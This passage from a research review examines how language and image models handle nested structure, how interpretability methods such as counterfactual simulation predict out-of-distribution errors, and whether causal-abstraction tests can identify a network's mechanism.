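A direct test would erase the depth information between the two layers of Sharma and colleagues' networks, confirm with newly trained linear and nonlinear probes that it is gone, and then run the second layer. If that layer's head could no longer find the top of the stack, but still could after random removals of the same size, that would be good evidence that the head searches by depth. If the head still found the correct bracket after depth was erased, it would have to be using something else, such as position. None of the four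 studies ran this test.

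## Predicting failures in pretrained language models and image classifiers

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks that researchers trained for their experiments. Two studies have used internal measurements to predict failures in pretrained models, one in a language model and one in image classifiers. These studies can show whether internal diagnosis works in larger models, but not whether it would catch a wrong rule for nested inputs, because their tasks are not hierarchical. Most tests of nesting in large language models measure only outputs.

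### Nesting in large language models

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested language models on centre-embedded sentences with one to six nested clauses. They paired each plausible sentence, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced," with an implausible one of the same structure, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted." A model can do well on the plausible sentences without following the structure if it matches nouns with the verbs that usually go with them. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on simple questions about who did what, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

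| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 38. The paired sentences have the same depth and almost the same length, so neither depth nor length can explain the gap. Many of the correct answers on deep plausible sentences must have depended on plausibility. Reasoning nearly closed the gap on these questions. Plausibility made little difference on some other questions, such as "What did the entity that was startled do?"

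Later models also struggle with deep structures. Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, gave models the grammar of an invented programming language and asked them to turn instructions into programs with up to ten levels of nesting. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the required structure 39.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini's programs had the right effect in 60.5% of cases but the required structure in only 6%. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since different programs can do the same thing. Mimo-V2-flash, the only model tested at several depths, produced the required structure 39% of the time at a maximum depth of 2 but only 0.5% of the time at 20. Deeper programs are usually longer, however, so this doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

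In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) separated depth from length. The models they tested read a set of logical rules and facts and had to decide whether a statement followed. Proving the statement could require first proving two others, each of which depended on further statements, for up to 22 levels. Depth here means the number of levels in a tree-shaped proof, not nesting in a sentence or bracket string. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the eight models, scored 67% at depth 20, where guessing gives 50%.

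The deepest problems were also hundreds of times longer than the shallowest. To control for length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four other models questions of different depths about the same sets of rules. With the typical length fixed at about 2,600 tokens, average accuracy still fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, though length also had a separate effect.

Some correct answers came with wrong reasons. Half the statements were unprovable because one necessary fact had been altered. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable statements, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, they attributed the rejection to facts that were provable. These summaries may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they don't support the idea that it followed the proof. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected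 91 unprovable statements, but it also rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones. Its accuracy would have been 91% on a test with only unprovable statements, but it was at most 47% on the balanced set.

Other tests of nesting are harder to interpret because length or distance could explain their results. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five models whether strings of up to 500 brackets were properly nested. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with length towards a floor, but they did not vary depth separately. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that syntax probes did better on the more deeply nested verbs of centre-embedded sentences, where the innermost subject is also the closest to its verb.

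Breaking a nested problem into single steps can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a test of eleven open-weight models on evaluating nested function calls. When the models had to give the value in one go, none scored above 15% on calls nested eight levels deep. When they solved one level at a time, eight of them improved from 1–15% to 43–99% at the same depth, while the other three gained almost nothing. The eight that improved could usually carry out each step but could not reliably chain eight together.

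Finding out what goes wrong in a particular computation requires looking inside the model. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined the internals of language models as they closed brackets in code. All of the models could close one or two brackets, but most did poorly with three or four. The study attributes the errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model. These resemble the competing subnetworks that Ahuja and colleagues found in transformers trained to form questions.

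### Finding an intermediate step

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a given prompt correctly. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways.

| Task | Changes that make the prompts OOD |
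|---|---|
| Name the person mentioned only once in a short text | Chinese names; a reworded question |
| Say whether a price lies within a range | Another currency symbol; typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | A Japanese template; example cities all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; a false hint among the options |
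| Obey an instruction not to identify Harry Potter passages | Longer passages; a reworded question |

Huang and colleagues call a prompt OOD if it changes something irrelevant to the task, regardless of what Llama's training data contained. They looked for changes that noticeably lowered accuracy. The drops ranged from 1 percentage point for longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for the reworded question about names.

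Their method starts from a proposed set of intermediate steps. For the price task, earlier research had suggested two checks:

- P: is the price above the lower bound?
- Q: is the price below the upper bound?

The answer is "yes" if both are true. In the theory of causal abstraction, P and Q are variables of a high-level model, a simple description that may or may not match what the network does. To find where the network represents P, if it does, one swaps activations between prompts:

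1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly. The *base* might ask whether $3 lies between $5 and $9, so P is false and the answer is "no". The *source* might ask whether $6 lies between $4 and $8, so P is true.
2. Work out what the answer to the base should be if P came from the source. Because $3 is below $9, Q is true, so changing P to true should change the answer to "yes".
3. Run the model on both prompts. During the base run, replace part of one internal vector with the same part from the source run.
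4. Check whether the model now answers "yes".

The replacement in step 3 is

r_new = r_base + WᵀW(r_source − r_base)

The rows of W are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the swap changes the vector only along their directions. Training adjusts W, but not the model, so that as many swaps as possible give the expected answer. Huang and colleagues trained W on 10,000 pairs of prompts and tried different layers and tokens. In the price task, P worked best in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

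A successful swap is stronger evidence than the damage from removing a probe's direction, because it changes the answer in the way the proposed steps predict. But Huang and colleagues also found that some early-layer representations predicted errors poorly even though they controlled the answer well. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

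### From intermediate steps to predictions

*Counterfactual simulation* uses the same swaps on a new prompt. Suppose the model answers "yes" when asked whether £6 lies between £4 and £8. If it used the two checks, P must have been true. To test this, one can insert the representation of P from this run into the run for the $3 prompt, where P is false and the answer is "no". That should change the answer to "yes". If it doesn't, the model probably reached its answer about the £6 item in some other way, and that answer is more likely to be wrong.

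Other features of the base prompt can affect the result, so the method repeats the swap with k different base prompts that the model answered correctly. In the simplest version, the score is the share of swaps that succeed:

score = (1/k) Σ_i [answer after swap i = expected answer i]

The square brackets equal 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For the price task, the method has to check both P and Q. The model may also use a shortcut and answer "no" as soon as P is false, without checking Q.

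*Value probing* avoids the repeated runs. It trains a linear classifier on the located part of the vector to distinguish a variable's possible values, such as P true and P false. For a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. A score near 0.5 for P means the vector lies between the two groups, so the model may not have determined whether P is true.

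Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its output) and with probes trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is again the AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. On OOD prompts, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods and did best on eight of the ten changes. The table shows six of them.

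| Change | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: false hint | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

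The price result shows that familiar data can be a poor guide to which predictor to trust. On in-distribution prompts, the probe at the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A new currency symbol lowered the probe's score to 0.627, not far above guessing. In the city task, confidence became less useful as the model made more mistakes. The best score for a confidence-based predictor fell from 0.933 with example cities from Vietnam to 0.739 with cities from Suriname, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

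Counterfactual simulation is weaker when the proposed steps describe little of the task. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out an answer in algebra or law. On in-distribution exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. Its lead on the reworded Harry Potter prompts is smaller than the variation between runs. Its score also depends on how outputs are compared. For the currency change, it scored 0.856 when comparing the "yes" or "no" in the outputs, but only 0.624 when comparing the probabilities of the output's tokens. Value probing was usually weaker than counterfactual simulation, scoring 0.611 for Chinese names.

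Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role are more robust predictors. The clearest test applies the same kind of probe to the located causal variables and to the background features outside them. Averaged over the ten OOD changes, the probes scored 0.78 on the causal variables and 0.68 on the background features. But the background features did better on three changes, by a clear margin for the reworded question about names. A causal role therefore makes a feature more likely to remain useful but does not guarantee it. The rest of counterfactual simulation's advantage may come from the repeated swaps, which test how the model uses a representation.

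The AUROC is also a poor guide to how many warnings would be false. With the new currency symbol, the model was right 91% of the time, so it made about 90 errors in 1,000 answers. Suppose a detector caught 80% of the errors and also flagged 20% of the right answers, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.86. It would flag 72 wrong answers and 182 right ones. Most of the warnings would be false, though they could still help someone decide which answers to check.

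There is less evidence on larger models. In an in-distribution test of the city task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 on a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 0.649 for confidence. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-weight model, where confidence alone scored 0.898, because it required too much computation.

### Geometric markers in image classifiers

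In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for a number, measured on familiar images, that would predict how useful a network's features are for new kinds of object. They did not try to identify any intermediate steps. They compare their approach to using cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone understood the biology.

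An image classifier turns each picture into a vector just before its final layer. The vectors for all pictures of one class, such as cats, form a cloud. A simple measure of how many directions the cloud spreads in is the *participation ratio*:

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Chou and colleagues' *effective dimension* is a related measure that gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. Their second main marker, *effective utility*, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds without making the classes correspondingly easier to separate.

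Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures, including ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, random seed and optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To measure out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its vectors for pictures from new classes in two other collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

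Low effective dimension and low effective utility on the familiar classes consistently predicted poor performance on the new ones. The participation ratio was also a strong predictor, while in-distribution accuracy was a weak and inconsistent one. Other things being equal, a lower effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with a low effective dimension rely on fewer features, which suit the familiar classes but leave out distinctions that new classes need. They did not test this by changing the dimension directly.

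Chou and colleagues then applied the markers to 20 publicly available architectures, each with two sets of weights trained on ImageNet. The newer version always had higher ImageNet accuracy. If both markers were clearly higher for one version, they predicted that it would do better on nine other image datasets, including ones of flowers, cars and skin lesions. Fourteen architectures met this criterion, and the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73.02%. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37.22% of the time.

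The second figure appears to cover all 20 architectures, since it corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons. On the 14 with a verdict, ImageNet accuracy would have been right about a third of the time, so the contrast holds. But ImageNet accuracy is an easy predictor to beat here, because the older version usually transferred better. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67.5%. The markers pointed to the older version for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their advantage over that rule comes entirely from WideResNet, for which they correctly pointed to the newer version. On the two largest vision transformers, the markers were right in only five of 18 comparisons.

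The comparison with public models is therefore weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. It also doesn't set the two chosen markers apart from other geometric measures and combinations, which were right between 62% and 76% of the time. The forecasts apply only to new classes. When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but corrupted the pictures with noise, fog or pixelation, ID accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

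### Single answers and whole models

Huang and colleagues' result favours features with a causal role, while Chou and colleagues had some success with measures whose causal role is unknown. They can both be right because the first result is about predicting which of a network's answers are wrong, and the second is about comparing networks. Effective dimension is one number for a whole network, so it cannot identify individual wrong answers. It can help compare networks as long as it varies with OOD performance, even if both depend on something else, such as the training settings. The forecasts from hierarchical heads in bracket classifiers also relied on a correlation across networks.

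A measure can be used to judge a single answer only if it varies between inputs to the same network. A feature that correlates with correct answers on familiar prompts, but doesn't cause them, may stop correlating when the wording changes. We have more reason to expect the correlation to hold if the answer depends on the feature.

The two methods also require different things in advance.

| | Counterfactual simulation | Geometric markers |
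|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Whether one answer is right | Which network's features will suit new classes better |
| Knowledge of the task | A proposed set of intermediate steps | The class of each familiar image |
| Preparation | Prompts the model answers correctly, and thousands of swaps to locate the variables | Many trained networks with known OOD results, to find out which markers work |
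| OOD data for a new forecast | The prompt in question | None |

Causal evidence can also be used to assess whole models, not only single answers. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in vision transformers to choose between models before deployment and to monitor a model afterwards.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Chou and colleagues tried their method on nested inputs. For a centre-embedded sentence, counterfactual simulation would need a proposed variable, such as which noun is the subject of the last verb, and a place where the model represents it. Swapping the variable's value between sentences should change the answer to "Who meowed?" in a predictable way. The sentences used to locate the variable would have to include implausible ones. Otherwise the swapped representation might encode the noun that usually goes with the verb, which is often also the subject in plausible sentences.

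## Whether any test can identify the mechanism

Swap experiments start from a proposed set of intermediate steps and check whether a network's outputs change as they would if it followed those steps. Even if every swap succeeds, a different set of steps might have passed the same test. Success is weaker evidence for the proposed steps when more alternatives would also have passed.

### Same function, different steps

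When two rules agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, testing a network on a string where they disagree, such as `())(()`, can show which one it has learned. But counting depth and deleting matched pairs give the same answer on every string, provided neither procedure runs out of memory. Even knowing the network's output for every possible input, and therefore the function it computes, would not show which of these two mechanisms it uses.

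The smallest standard example is *exclusive-or*, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "a or b, but not both" (the not-both method) or as "a without b, or b without a" (the one-alone method).

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
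| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The not-both method first computes "a or b" and "a and b", while the one-alone method first computes "a and not b" and "b and not a". Both methods give the same outputs, so only evidence from inside a network could show which one it uses.

Suppose a network contains a neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1. This neuron may be the "a and b" step of the not-both method or a by-product that the output ignores. To find out, one can run the network on (1, 1), where the answer is 0, and replace the neuron's value with its value on (1, 0). If the neuron is the "a and b" step, the replacement makes "a and b" false while "a or b" stays true, so the answer should change to 1. If the network instead uses the one-alone method and gets its answer from other neurons, the answer should stay at 0.

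### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Let v(x) be the value of one of the algorithm's intermediate variables on input x, and let g(x, v) be the algorithm's output on x when someone sets that variable to v. For a base input x_b and a source input x_s, the algorithm predicts that a swap will produce

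g(x_b, v(x_s))

Making the matching swap in the network requires an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that re-expresses the network's internal vector in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The experimenter replaces those coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, uses φ⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and runs the remaining layers. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the output matches the prediction for every base, source, and variable or combination of variables. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the share that match, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

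The map is necessary because networks rarely represent separate variables in separate neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and classifies whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Earlier experiments on this network had found no sets of neurons that held these results separately, but after the coordinates of a hidden layer were rotated, the swaps had the effects the algorithm predicts.

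### How many explanations a small network allows

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive-or and counted the explanations that passed the field's usual tests. With only two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They searched in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They kept every circuit that gave the right answers when run alone, and then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or roughly 45,500 explanations.
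- *Algorithm first.* They listed 56 logical formulas that compute exclusive-or and picked two algorithms to look for in the network. Swaps succeeded every time for 159 different placements, and both algorithms had at least one.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

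Some of this variety is trivial. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection that makes no difference, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that adding an idle variable to a faithful description always yields another faithful description. Exclusive-or is also an unusually weak test because, apart from random noise, it has only four inputs, and so only 16 combinations of base and source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, but stopped falling at about four functions. The success of both algorithms is a more serious problem, because they have different steps but passed the same causal test in the same network.

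The problem doesn't seem to vanish in somewhat larger networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves more generally that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast that many of them produce nearly the same final vector.

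But different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five pretrained language models for the simple task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They used common tokens to find some circuits and rare tokens to find others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on other kinds too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have detected a difference in mechanism, because they did so in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules. The circuits here therefore differed mostly because the search method picks among interchangeable connections.

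Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices an analyst could reasonably make and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

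A behaviour may also have several explanations because the network has more than one pathway that can produce it alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this *overdetermination*. Two explanations could then both be true, but it would be wrong to present either as the whole mechanism.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In Méloux and colleagues' search, the algorithm's variables had to correspond to sets of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

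1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings can.
2. Different inputs produce different vectors in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one vector that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Exclusive-or shows roughly why this is possible. Suppose a network gives each of the four inputs its own internal vector. A map can then identify the input from the vector, compute the values the not-both method would store for it, and put them in separate coordinates. If we swap the value of "a and b" from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the method predicts an output of 0. So φ⁻¹ only has to return a vector that makes the later layers output 0, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. Another map could do the same for the one-alone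 method, or for a method with pointless extra steps. Each map contains its method's steps, whether or not the network does.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on the inputs under study, so it doesn't imply that a network following the equal-count rule on all strings also implements the nested rule. But if the study covers only strings on which the two rules agree, such as Li and colleagues' in-distribution (ID) strings, algorithms for both rules solve the task, and either could pass every swap test with an unrestricted map. Swaps between familiar inputs may therefore fail to identify both the rule the network follows and the mechanism it uses.

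The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as the maps. In one task, a language model had to name the recipient in a short story about one person giving something to another. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models fail the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The map must have supplied much of the computation that the swaps seemed to reveal in the model.

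These maps worked on held-out stories with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the training and test stories had no names in common. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this failure, just as a test on familiar structures did not reveal the flaws in Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks.

### Limits on the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps that could only rotate or reflect the coordinates, swap accuracy roughly followed the language model's progress on the task during training. With the most complex maps, swap accuracy was near perfect throughout, even before training began. The same trade-off arises with probes.

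But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Networks may store some information in forms that no linear map can isolate, so allowing only linear maps could miss real variables, while allowing more complex ones risks finding variables that aren't there.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, which no competent model of English should allow. A simplified version shows how a linear map can create this link. Suppose one coordinate, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but the later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, n, produces a plural verb when positive and a singular verb when negative. The map rewrites (g, n) as (g, n − g).

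| Subject | (g, n) | (g, n − g) |
|---|---|---|
| The man | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| The woman | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |

Copying the first new coordinate from "the woman" into the run on "the man" gives (1, 0). Converting back means adding the first coordinate to the second, which gives g = 1 and n = 1. The verb becomes plural, so gender seems to control number, but only the map connects the two.

The experimenters found such links in a pretrained language model with a billion weights. They also found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, where the proposed variable was plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens. The experimenters trained a linear map to find this carry in the model, and swaps made with the map could change the tens digit as the carry step predicts. Yet removing the two directions the map used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1%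 to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.

A small loss does not prove that the model ignores those directions, because other parts of the model may compensate or the carry may remain readable elsewhere. Jiang's refit check is meant to catch this problem. As further evidence, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could line up. A successful swap therefore needs a second check to test whether the information that sets the variable also normally changes the output.

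### A defence of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and compare it with an old philosophical puzzle. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. One response is to require that the mapping also preserve causes and effects, as causal abstraction does. The theorem shows that even this requirement allows too many mappings.

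They reply that a network can implement an algorithm without being well explained by it. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which a map exists, however contrived, because each map gives someone a way to control the network's outputs. But people usually want an explanation to tell them what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with either.

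For example, suppose a child can say whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair shows shapes and the other faces. If the child does this by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' work on language models as evidence that variables located with linear maps can support such predictions.

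The failure on new names fits this reply well, since the contrived maps stopped working when the inputs changed. But Geiger and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the maps required by the theorem could not be learned. Sutter and colleagues learned near-perfect maps for most of the algorithms they tried, and learning failed mainly for one that stores a copy of the first item. The reply also relies on evidence from new inputs to choose between algorithms. If two algorithms keep making the same correct predictions on those inputs, it gives no reason to prefer either.

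*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes another safeguard, which is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a significance level below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. This check would expose maps that can fit an algorithm to any network, but it could not distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and fail on the random ones.

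### What an explanation is for

Whether these results are a serious problem depends on what we want from an explanation. In philosophy of science, *realists* hold that a good theory describes what is really there, while *instrumentalists* ask only that it predict what we observe.

A realist about neural networks wants to know the steps that the network takes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this aim in its definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about real features of the model. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field's guiding belief is that networks have a mechanistic description that people can uncover and understand.

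The case for realism is stronger for networks than for brains, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them. There is also a practical case, because someone who knows the steps a network follows can predict where it will fail, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuit for closing lists, and can tell which part to repair. Knowing the steps should also help predict what further training will change.

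The non-identifiability results are a direct objection to the aim of identifying a network's mechanism. If several incompatible algorithms pass every available test, a researcher has no grounds for saying that the network uses one rather than another.

The best reply is that the results show only that particular tests are weak, not that there is no fact to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists can keep their view but need evidence that singles out one explanation. More varied interventions can eliminate some rival explanations, and limits on the map can eliminate others. If several remain, researchers can report them all, and the steps they all share are better supported than any single explanation.

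This is a good reply, but it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will remain. The paper describes a case in which two equally simple explanations are mirror images of each other, so we couldn't choose between them using a general preference for simplicity. A realist can always fall back on the complete list of weights and activations, which is unique, but the explanation was meant to simplify that list.

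Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of their bracket networks and require only that it predict how the networks label unfamiliar strings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a related view, constructive empiricism, which lets researchers use a feature for prediction and control without claiming it is one of the model's real concepts.

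This aim has its own strengths. Engineers specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail, and a similar specification for a network would be useful even if nobody knew its exact steps. Other sciences rely on correlations too, and Li and colleagues cite the link geneticists found between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. Predictions are also easy to check, and they can succeed when a simple causal explanation fails, as happened with the sign-matching heads.

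The main objection is that a correlation alone gives no reason to expect it to hold in new cases. Hierarchical heads predicted behaviour less well in networks with unfamiliar training settings. Knowing the mechanism could at least suggest which changes would affect the correlation.

Li and colleagues can answer that causal findings have the same weakness. In their networks, an ablation's effect on in-distribution (ID) strings was a poor guide to its effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. A correct description of what those heads do on ID strings would therefore have led to wrong predictions about OOD strings. The instrumentalist can also adopt any proposed mechanism that improves predictions without claiming that it is the only true description.

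That answer is a reason not to presume that causal evidence always extends further, but it doesn't provide the missing predictions. Li and colleagues could check their correlation across hundreds of networks, but a developer with one large model has to rely on correlations from other models or on an account of the steps this model takes.
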